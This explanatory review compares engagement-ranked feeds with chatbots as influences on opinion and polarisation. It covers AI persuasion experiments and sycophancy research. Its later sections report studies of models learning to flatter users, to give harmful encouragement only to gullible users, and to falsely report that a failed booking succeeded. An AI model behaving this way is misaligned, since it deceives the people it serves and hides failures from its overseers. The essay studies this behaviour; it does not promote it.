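*Illusion of knowledge through Facebook news?* (Schäfer, 2020) found that people who saw many news posts felt more knowledgeable than they were, whereas reading full articles improved both people's knowledge and their assessment of it. Feeling knowledgeable was related to people's attitudes and behaviour, but actual knowledge was not. The American experiment's result may have been more reassuring because its mock feed contained only one preview on the subject. Schäfer suggests that repetition may create the feeling of knowledge, since several outlets post about the same events and the algorithm favours similar posts. If so, the feeling has much the same source as correlation neglect.

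### Learning about aliens from a personalised feed

Neither Facebook experiment tested personalised ranking. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner tested it in a laboratory in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*. Their participants learned to tell apart eight categories of invented aliens that varied in six features. According to ScienceBlog's *Recommendation Algorithms Change How You Learn, Not Just What You See*, the researchers chose aliens to exclude the influence of earlier beliefs and values. Each alien belonged to a definite category, so the researchers could also compare participants' confidence with their accuracy.

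The researchers adapted their algorithm from one designed for a video platform. Their version kept a running estimate of how likely the learner was to look at each feature. The estimate started at 0.5, and if the learner looked at a feature in eight of the first ten trials, it rose to 0.75. The algorithm then favoured aliens that it predicted the learner would examine most fully, much as a video site favours clips that it predicts people will watch. It drew each alien from the 12 highest-ranked of 32, so learners saw some categories much more often than others.

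Over 128 trials, learners given a personalised selection looked at fewer features and formed less accurate ideas of the categories than a control group that saw all the categories equally often. They were also more confident than their accuracy warranted, including about wrong answers. According to Brandon Turner, one of the researchers, people who follow an algorithm miss information but assume that what they do know also applies to things they have never seen.

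This is the most direct evidence here that personalisation itself can cause overconfidence, but the control group had an advantage besides its more varied selection. The researchers told it to look at every feature, while the other learners could skip some. Another group could skip features but did not have the personalised selection, and its members explored more evenly than the personalised groups, which suggests that the algorithm contributed to the narrower exploration.

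People also know more about politics than about imaginary aliens, and they have friends, newspapers and experience to correct what a feed tells them. Researchers could test whether real feeds have the same effect by adding a question to field experiments like the one by Stray and colleagues, in which participants tried to tell real headlines from altered ones. If participants also stated how likely each of their answers was to be right, researchers could compare confidence with accuracy under each ranking. Five headlines would be too few to judge any one person's overconfidence, but with thousands of participants, researchers could detect a difference between the groups.

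## What deliberate persuasion by targeted messages and chatbots does to opinion

A ranked feed may change people's opinions as a side effect, but a formula like X's contains no target opinion. Political campaigns and advertisers, by contrast, decide in advance what they want people to think, buy or do, and choose messages to bring that about. The same tool can therefore have opposite effects when different senders use it.

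In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund would leave the investor with more money however the market moved, though this was hard to see. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it, and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, but less, and when both promoted the worse fund, the bank's chatbot lowered the share of good choices by 13.6 points more than the advisers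 did.

### When persuasion widens the gap

Successful persuasion does not necessarily polarise. Suppose again that a left-leaning group averages 40 on a policy scale and an equally large right-leaning group averages 60. The table shows how different persuaders could affect the two groups.

| What happens | Left group | Right group | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
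| A right-wing persuader moves everyone by 6 | 46 | 66 | 20 | 56 |
| A right-wing persuader moves opponents by 10 and supporters by 2 | 50 | 62 | 12 | 56 |
| A right-wing persuader moves opponents by 2 and supporters by 10 | 42 | 70 | 28 | 56 |
| Two rival persuaders each push their own supporters outward by 6 | 34 | 66 | 32 | 50 |
| Two rival persuaders each win over their opponents by 6 | 46 | 54 | 8 | 50 |

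The change in the gap equals the right group's movement minus the left group's, counting movement to the right as positive. A single right-wing persuader raises the overall average to 56 in all three cases, but the gap can stay the same, shrink or grow. It grows if supporters move further than opponents, which seems to be roughly what happened when Gauthier and colleagues turned on X's algorithm. With two rival persuaders, the average may not move at all, and the gap depends on whom each one reaches.

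In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) modelled campaigns that choose which groups to reach on social media. With some parameters taken from real data, the best strategy in the model was to target groups that favoured the opponent. If both campaigns did this and changed people's minds, the gap between the two sides' opinions would narrow.

But targeted messages could also change the result of an election without changing anyone's opinion, if they keep a campaign's opponents at home. In the 2016 American election, undisclosed groups used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find non-white voters and discourage them from voting. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, concluded that such targeting probably lowered turnout.

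### What targeting adds

Microtargeting uses data about individuals to choose which message each of them sees. It became notorious after 2016, when the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at voters. Much of the alarm came from the idea that a message works far better if it suits the reader's personality.

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested that idea with real advertisements on Facebook. They inferred people's personalities from the pages they had liked. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted. In the first of three campaigns, they showed women a beauty retailer's advertisements, designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54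 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one, though no more likely to click.

That ratio sounds large because purchases were rare. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Matched advertisements produced about 151 purchases per million people reached and mismatched advertisements about 98, so matching added 53 purchases per million. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching helped among people who preferred the familiar but made no significant difference among those who liked novelty.

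Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that these were not truly randomised experiments. Facebook's software decides which users see an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who saw the matched advertisements may have differed from those who saw the others. Sharp and colleagues argued that the results refuted psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disputed this in *Reply to Sharp et al.* (2018). Even if the original results are right, they concern responses to advertisements for cosmetics and phone games, not changes in political opinion.

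Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political targeting in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). MIT News describes the design in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people first watched one of many video advertisements about an American immigration bill or a universal basic income, or saw only basic information. The researchers used their answers to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new people either the advertisement that had worked best overall, one picked at random, one the model had picked for them, or only the basic information.

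Targeting advertisements by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Adding further characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not help further. The gain from targeting varied widely between the two policies tested, and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common type of campaign.

Targeting adds much only if people respond very differently to the same message, and for most political messages they seem not to. Suppose one advertisement moves Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 3, and another moves both by 4. Either one moves an evenly split audience by 4 points on average. Sending each party the advertisement that moves it more raises this only to 4.5. If the first advertisement instead moved only Democrats and the second only Republicans, each by 8 points, targeting would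 double the average effect from 4 to 8.

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader, but so far this tailoring has not made messages much more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages with or without information about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the best untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

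Simchon and colleagues (2024) are more worried about targeting in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. Across four studies, people found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when they matched their personality. The researchers calculate that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, which could decide a close election. But they counted anyone who rated an advertisement above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale as persuaded, and people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that matched messages were still more persuasive when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

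In these political experiments, messages matched to the recipient were sometimes slightly more persuasive than unmatched ones. Targeting could affect polarisation more through the choice of audience than through matching. A campaign that sent messages only to its own supporters might make their views more extreme, even if they all received the same messages.

### Chatbots that argue for one side of an issue

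Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how much this helps. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the model to argue for the position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared these participants with others who had no persuasive conversation.

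Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards the model's position, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message that it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points. (In a smaller experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, four kinds of AI persuasion generally moved people 2.5 to 4 points away from their starting positions, but conversation had no clear advantage over a single generic message.)

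Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a fitted trend of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The way a company adjusts a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Using information about the user to personalise messages mattered least, adding 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, which agrees with the earlier results on targeted messages.

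Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but they also tended to be less accurate then. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But when the researchers asked the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other approaches. The falsehoods do not appear to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up increased its false claims without making it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

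Combining the most persuasive conditions would move people's opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. In such conversations the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation. If people believed these claims as firmly as the accurate ones, they would become more overconfident about the facts. Ratings of agreement with a policy don't measure whether that happened, or whether people became surer of their opinions.

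A conversation moved people 9.4 points on average, but it moved those who had disagreed with the position at the start 15.2 points. If half of the participants had disagreed, the other half would have moved only 3.6 points on average, and the gap between the two halves would have shrunk by 11.6. When everyone hears the same side of an argument, most of the movement comes from people who have not yet accepted it, so opinion shifts and converges at the same time, as in the third row of the table above.

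Human persuaders no longer seem to have an advantage in written argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than even the experts. This makes campaigns more likely to use chatbots, but it does not show whether the chatbots would widen or narrow the gap between opposing sides.

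### Chatbots that campaign for rival candidates

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that campaigned for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

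Most of the movement again came from voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate, but accounts of the figures differ. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. Science News reports that Trump voters moved 2.3 points after talking to that chatbot, and that Harris voters moved almost 4 points after talking to the pro-Trump one. It also reports that voters who talked to a chatbot supporting their own candidate moved little.

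In the later experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Vargiu and Nai do not say why the American effects were smaller, but Americans in 2024 had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

These results suggest that rival chatbots would bring voters closer together if chance decided who talked to which. Half of each camp would talk to the other side's chatbot and move by 2 to 4 points, and the other half would barely move, so the gap would shrink by about 3 points. If people instead talked only to their own side's chatbot, the experiment suggests that the gap would hardly change. But voters who already rate their candidate at 95 out of 100 have little room to rise, so a support scale could miss an increase in their certainty. Voters outside an experiment can also choose which chatbot to use, or ignore all of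 them. (A chatbot that takes its position from the user, rather than from a campaign, could behave like a persuader for every side at once.)

Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not how they saw their own. The chatbots seldom changed anyone's planned vote. Greater warmth towards an opposing candidate would reduce one form of affective polarisation, but it might not extend to that candidate's voters, whom the chatbots were not meant to defend.

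Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those campaigning for left-leaning ones, even though both were instructed to be factual. Rival campaigns could therefore shift opinion by similar amounts but leave their audiences with different numbers of false beliefs.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

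Conspiracy theories, unlike preferences between candidates, can usually be judged right or wrong. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was as strong two months later, making it much more durable than the shifts in political opinion.

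Participants rated their belief on a scale from definitely false to definitely true, so a lower rating is also a loss of confidence. Someone who goes from 80 to 64 still thinks the theory is more likely true than not, but is less sure. If the theory is false, this person has become less overconfident. The gap between believers and sceptics also shrinks, from 70 points to 54 if the sceptics stay at 10.

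Later experiments confirmed that such conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and found that they can also increase it. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) reported that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on trust in machines. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

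People in this last experiment started out equally unsure and ended up on different sides because they were randomly assigned different persuaders. Opposing camps could form this way, though this isn't attitude polarisation in the usual sense, since there were no camps at the start. The experiment is also the clearest case here of a chatbot making people more confident of something with little good evidence behind it.

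### Writing with a biased assistant

Software can also persuade people without presenting an argument. Many email and writing programs now suggest how to finish a sentence, and these suggestions can favour one side of an issue. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

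Mor Naaman of Cornell and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. The abstract appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether people with criminal convictions should vote. In a later survey, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports that it occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Most participants thought the suggestions reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

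Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that people's views still shifted when the researchers warned them about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Disclosure also made little difference for microtargeted advertisements and the bank's chatbot.

If everyone used the same biased assistant, opinion would mainly shift towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one model could move a whole population's position on a policy. If an assistant at 5 drew groups at 2 and 4 a quarter of the way towards its position, they would end up at 2.75 and 4.25, and the gap between them would shrink from 2 to 1.5. The gap would grow only if the two groups used assistants with opposite biases. If the group at 2 used an assistant at 1 and the group at 4 used one at 5, the same pull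 would move them to 1.75 and 4.25, and the gap would grow to 2.5.

Repeating an attitude makes it clearer to the person who holds it, so someone who writes several paragraphs with a biased assistant might also become surer that the view is their own. An attitude scale from 1 to 5 doesn't measure this, but researchers could test it by asking people who wrote with or without the assistant how clear they are about their opinion and how sure they are that it is right.

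## Why chatbots agree with users, and how this compares with engagement ranking

The chatbots that campaigned for candidates or promoted a fund were instructed which position to take. An ordinary chatbot has no assigned position, but it often agrees with the user. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control each ask for its opinion, it may tell both that they are right, so neither hears the opposing case. This tendency seems to arise largely from how companies train chatbots, which partly resembles how other companies tune feeds.

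### How ratings turn into agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A preference model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the preference model gives agreement a higher score and the chatbot learns to agree.

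In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When users said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

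The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model labelled the answers on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

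Six points may sound harmless, but training can amplify a small preference. In the usual formula, the preference model's scores r satisfy

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so if raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55 per cent of the time, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what an idealised training process does with such a gap. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, their result reduces to

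new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

where β measures how hard the developer optimises for the score. The table applies this to an invented model that starts by endorsing a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% of the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
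| 45% of the time | 20% | 17% | 8% | 3% |

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with users, a model that usually corrects people can therefore become one that usually doesn't. An equally slight preference for correction almost removes the problem.

Real preference models seem to favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

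The results for Claude 2 were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that it gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but it was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so raters cannot be the only cause. Its preference model was also influenced by how well an answer was argued. The preference model chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the sycophantic answer 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

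*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by researchers at Meta, questions whether raters like flattery as such. Users are often right, and a good assistant should then agree with them, so the study counted agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. The difference was often largest where the user deserved agreement. It was smaller in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, and almost absent in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries.

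But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer to mistaken moral claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters disfavoured it by 2.3 points. How a company collects its ratings may therefore matter more than any universal human liking for praise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn a general habit of agreeing from examples in which the user was right.

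Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not automatically solve this. The same researchers had a language model write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They picked these values because judges applying them were likely to favour sycophancy. They did not ask for guides that rewarded flattery, but the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each guide. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average when the guide emphasised the value, and 36.9 per cent when it emphasised the opposite. This is a small effect, and it comes from values chosen to be unfavourable.

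### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

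OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and gives each a weight. The value model behind a feed works in much the same way. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an invented example, a frank answer to someone's weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

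The company's checks failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the model before release liked it, and it did well on automated tests, but none of those tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

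This is the clearest real-world case of user approval contributing to sycophancy, though it rests on the company's own early assessment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

### What models learn from users' thumbs-up

Before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested this kind of reward on its own in a simulation. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of answers that gave it. The model behaved well at first but learned within a few rounds to encourage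 them. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view their question implied, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and rated the false answer higher.

In another test, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from signs in their background, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change, so a company that checked only its model's average behaviour could miss serious harm to a small group.

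Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training and using other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The researchers designed the users' feedback and planted the hints, so the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often real users reward it.

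### Memory, profiles and long conversations

Chatbots can also adapt to a person without further training, because the software can add earlier conversations or a summary of the user to each new message. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for everyday tasks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster was at fault.

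Without any information about the user, the models were sycophantic in 30 to 73 per cent of answers. Adding a memory profile raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not significantly change it for GPT 5.1. The full conversations had smaller effects on the first three models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information itself.

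Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in a larger test with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

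For polarisation, it matters more whether a chatbot describes politics differently to different people. Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate how closely explanations of policies on topics such as immigration and taxes reflected their own views. Giving the model access to someone's conversations did not generally bring the explanations closer to that person's views. But where the model could correctly infer a user's politics, the match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This effect is limited because many everyday conversations reveal nothing about a user's politics, though a chatbot with years of memory would have more information to use.

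Chatbots also agree with users more as a conversation goes on. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who stubbornly held a mistaken belief and made a new argument in every message. The table shows how often four recent models had endorsed the false claim or stereotype after 5 and 25 turns.

| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
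|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2 to 8 per cent of cases, the model did not give the correct position even in its first answer, and the figures for false claims include these cases. Most of the other failures reflect pressure rather than ignorance. Where the researchers could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures they analysed. For example, DeepSeek's model correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, then accepted on the twelfth turn that the lights weigh cars, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

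Few real users would argue for 25 turns without being persuaded, so these rates are closer to a stress test than to everyday experience. Models show a similar drift on contested opinions under less pressure. In 44 per cent of the five-turn conversations in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model did not share the simulated user's view at the start but did by the end.

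### How sycophantic current models are

Measured rates of sycophancy in chatbots depend heavily on the test. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test that found it in 58 per cent of interactions, but that total includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, which agreed inappropriately between 0.2 and 48 per cent of the time when they had no information about the user. The average was 34 per cent when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when they seemed open to it.

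Which models give way most often also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models whether actions in short moral stories were wrong, then had a user push back. They compared the results with a control in which the model was asked to answer again without pushback. When the user confidently stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control, but when the user mildly questioned the answer without stating an opinion, the increase was only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, rankings under the two kinds of pressure were essentially unrelated. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. Most other models changed theirs far more often on stories where their answers had already varied, so a model with a low average rate may still change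 its verdict often on close questions, where people might most want an independent view.

Google's models illustrate the same difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash was the firmest of 17 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), reversing its stance on 5.3 per cent of topics, compared with 55.7 per cent for the small open model Mistral-7B. Gemini 3 Flash also did well in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text. Its rate was 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 34 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. Yet the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way most often in Tang and colleagues' tests of long conversations.

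More capable models were generally less sycophantic in the test of 17 models, but progress has not been steady. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and also tracks the opposite fault, which it calls "wet blanket" responses. All 102 models in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more supporting than opposing points, with no upward trend over time. Most of these researchers used the models through an API, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) indicates that API results may not match what people see in the chat app.

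### What findings about feeds predict for chatbots

Williams and colleagues note that developers can train chatbots on feedback from real or simulated users, as they do with recommender systems. The researchers expect similar commercial incentives to shape both. But the two products differ in ways that affect which findings about one apply to the other.

| | Engagement-ranked feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
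| Signal | Clicks, replies, shares and viewing time | Ratings of answers, along with rewards for correctness and safety |
| Supply | Posts that people have already written | Text written in response to the user |
| Audience | Public | Usually private |
| Typical failure | Provoking the user | Agreeing with the user |
| Feedback | Each action can change the next ranking | Periodic training, plus memory and conversation history |

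The difference in signal matters most for the conflict account. On X, an angry reply to a taunt helps promote it, whereas a user angered by a chatbot's answer is more likely to give it a thumbs-down, which counts against it. The evidence that X promotes provocative posts therefore gives little reason to expect provocative chatbots. Milli and colleagues' re-ranking study is a better guide. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted made the feed calmer, largely by removing the other side's posts. Training on approval also favours what people say they like, so it could produce a calm chatbot that seldom disagrees with users. This prediction would weaken if companies began to train chatbots mainly to prolong conversations, since an irritating answer can also keep a user typing.

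A feed can show only what somebody has posted, so a recommender soon runs out of videos promoting an unusual conspiracy theory if few people make them. A chatbot can write a new argument for the theory whenever a user asks. The low rates of extreme recommendations on YouTube therefore do not imply that chatbots rarely support extreme views. Clementson also argues that politicians learn from ranking to write more hostile posts. This has no close parallel in a private chat, where no politician competes for the user's attention.

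Feeds and chatbots can both give people one-sided information, and this is where laboratory findings about feeds should apply most directly to chatbots. Many of Enke's participants failed to allow for the hidden numbers that contradicted their first guess. Someone who asks a chatbot about a plan and gets four true points in favour and one against faces the same problem. Selected facts also seem to matter more than praise, since in an experiment that Iyer describes, agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme mainly by supplying facts on the user's side. Users may also show correlation neglect by treating ten supportive messages from one chatbot as ten independent opinions, though the shared source may be easier to notice than when ten accounts on a feed repeat one report.

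Several effects of feeds depend on other users being present. Users overestimate how outraged their opponents are, block people they disagree with, and adopt the habits of party members they meet online. None of this happens directly in a private chat, so hostility on X is a weak guide to what a chatbot does. A chatbot could still worsen someone's opinion of an absent opponent by endorsing a one-sided account of a quarrel. Experiments on individual users should capture more of the total effect for chatbots than for feeds, because changing one person's chatbot changes every answer that person gets, while changing one person's feed leaves their friends' posts as they were. Such experiments would still miss what chatbot users go on to tell other people.

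Provocation and agreement should also affect different outcomes. A provocative feed mainly risks making people feel less warmly towards opponents, while an agreeable chatbot seems more likely to affect how extreme their views are and how certain they feel. The small effects on affective polarisation in the Facebook experiments are therefore weak evidence about chatbots, especially as those experiments did not focus on certainty. Liu and colleagues' finding that slanted videos did not consistently change policy attitudes is more relevant, because it suggests that showing people content from their own side may have little effect on their attitudes in the short term. But unlike a chatbot, a video cannot answer a viewer's particular doubts, and GPT-4o changed people's opinions more in conversation than with a written message.

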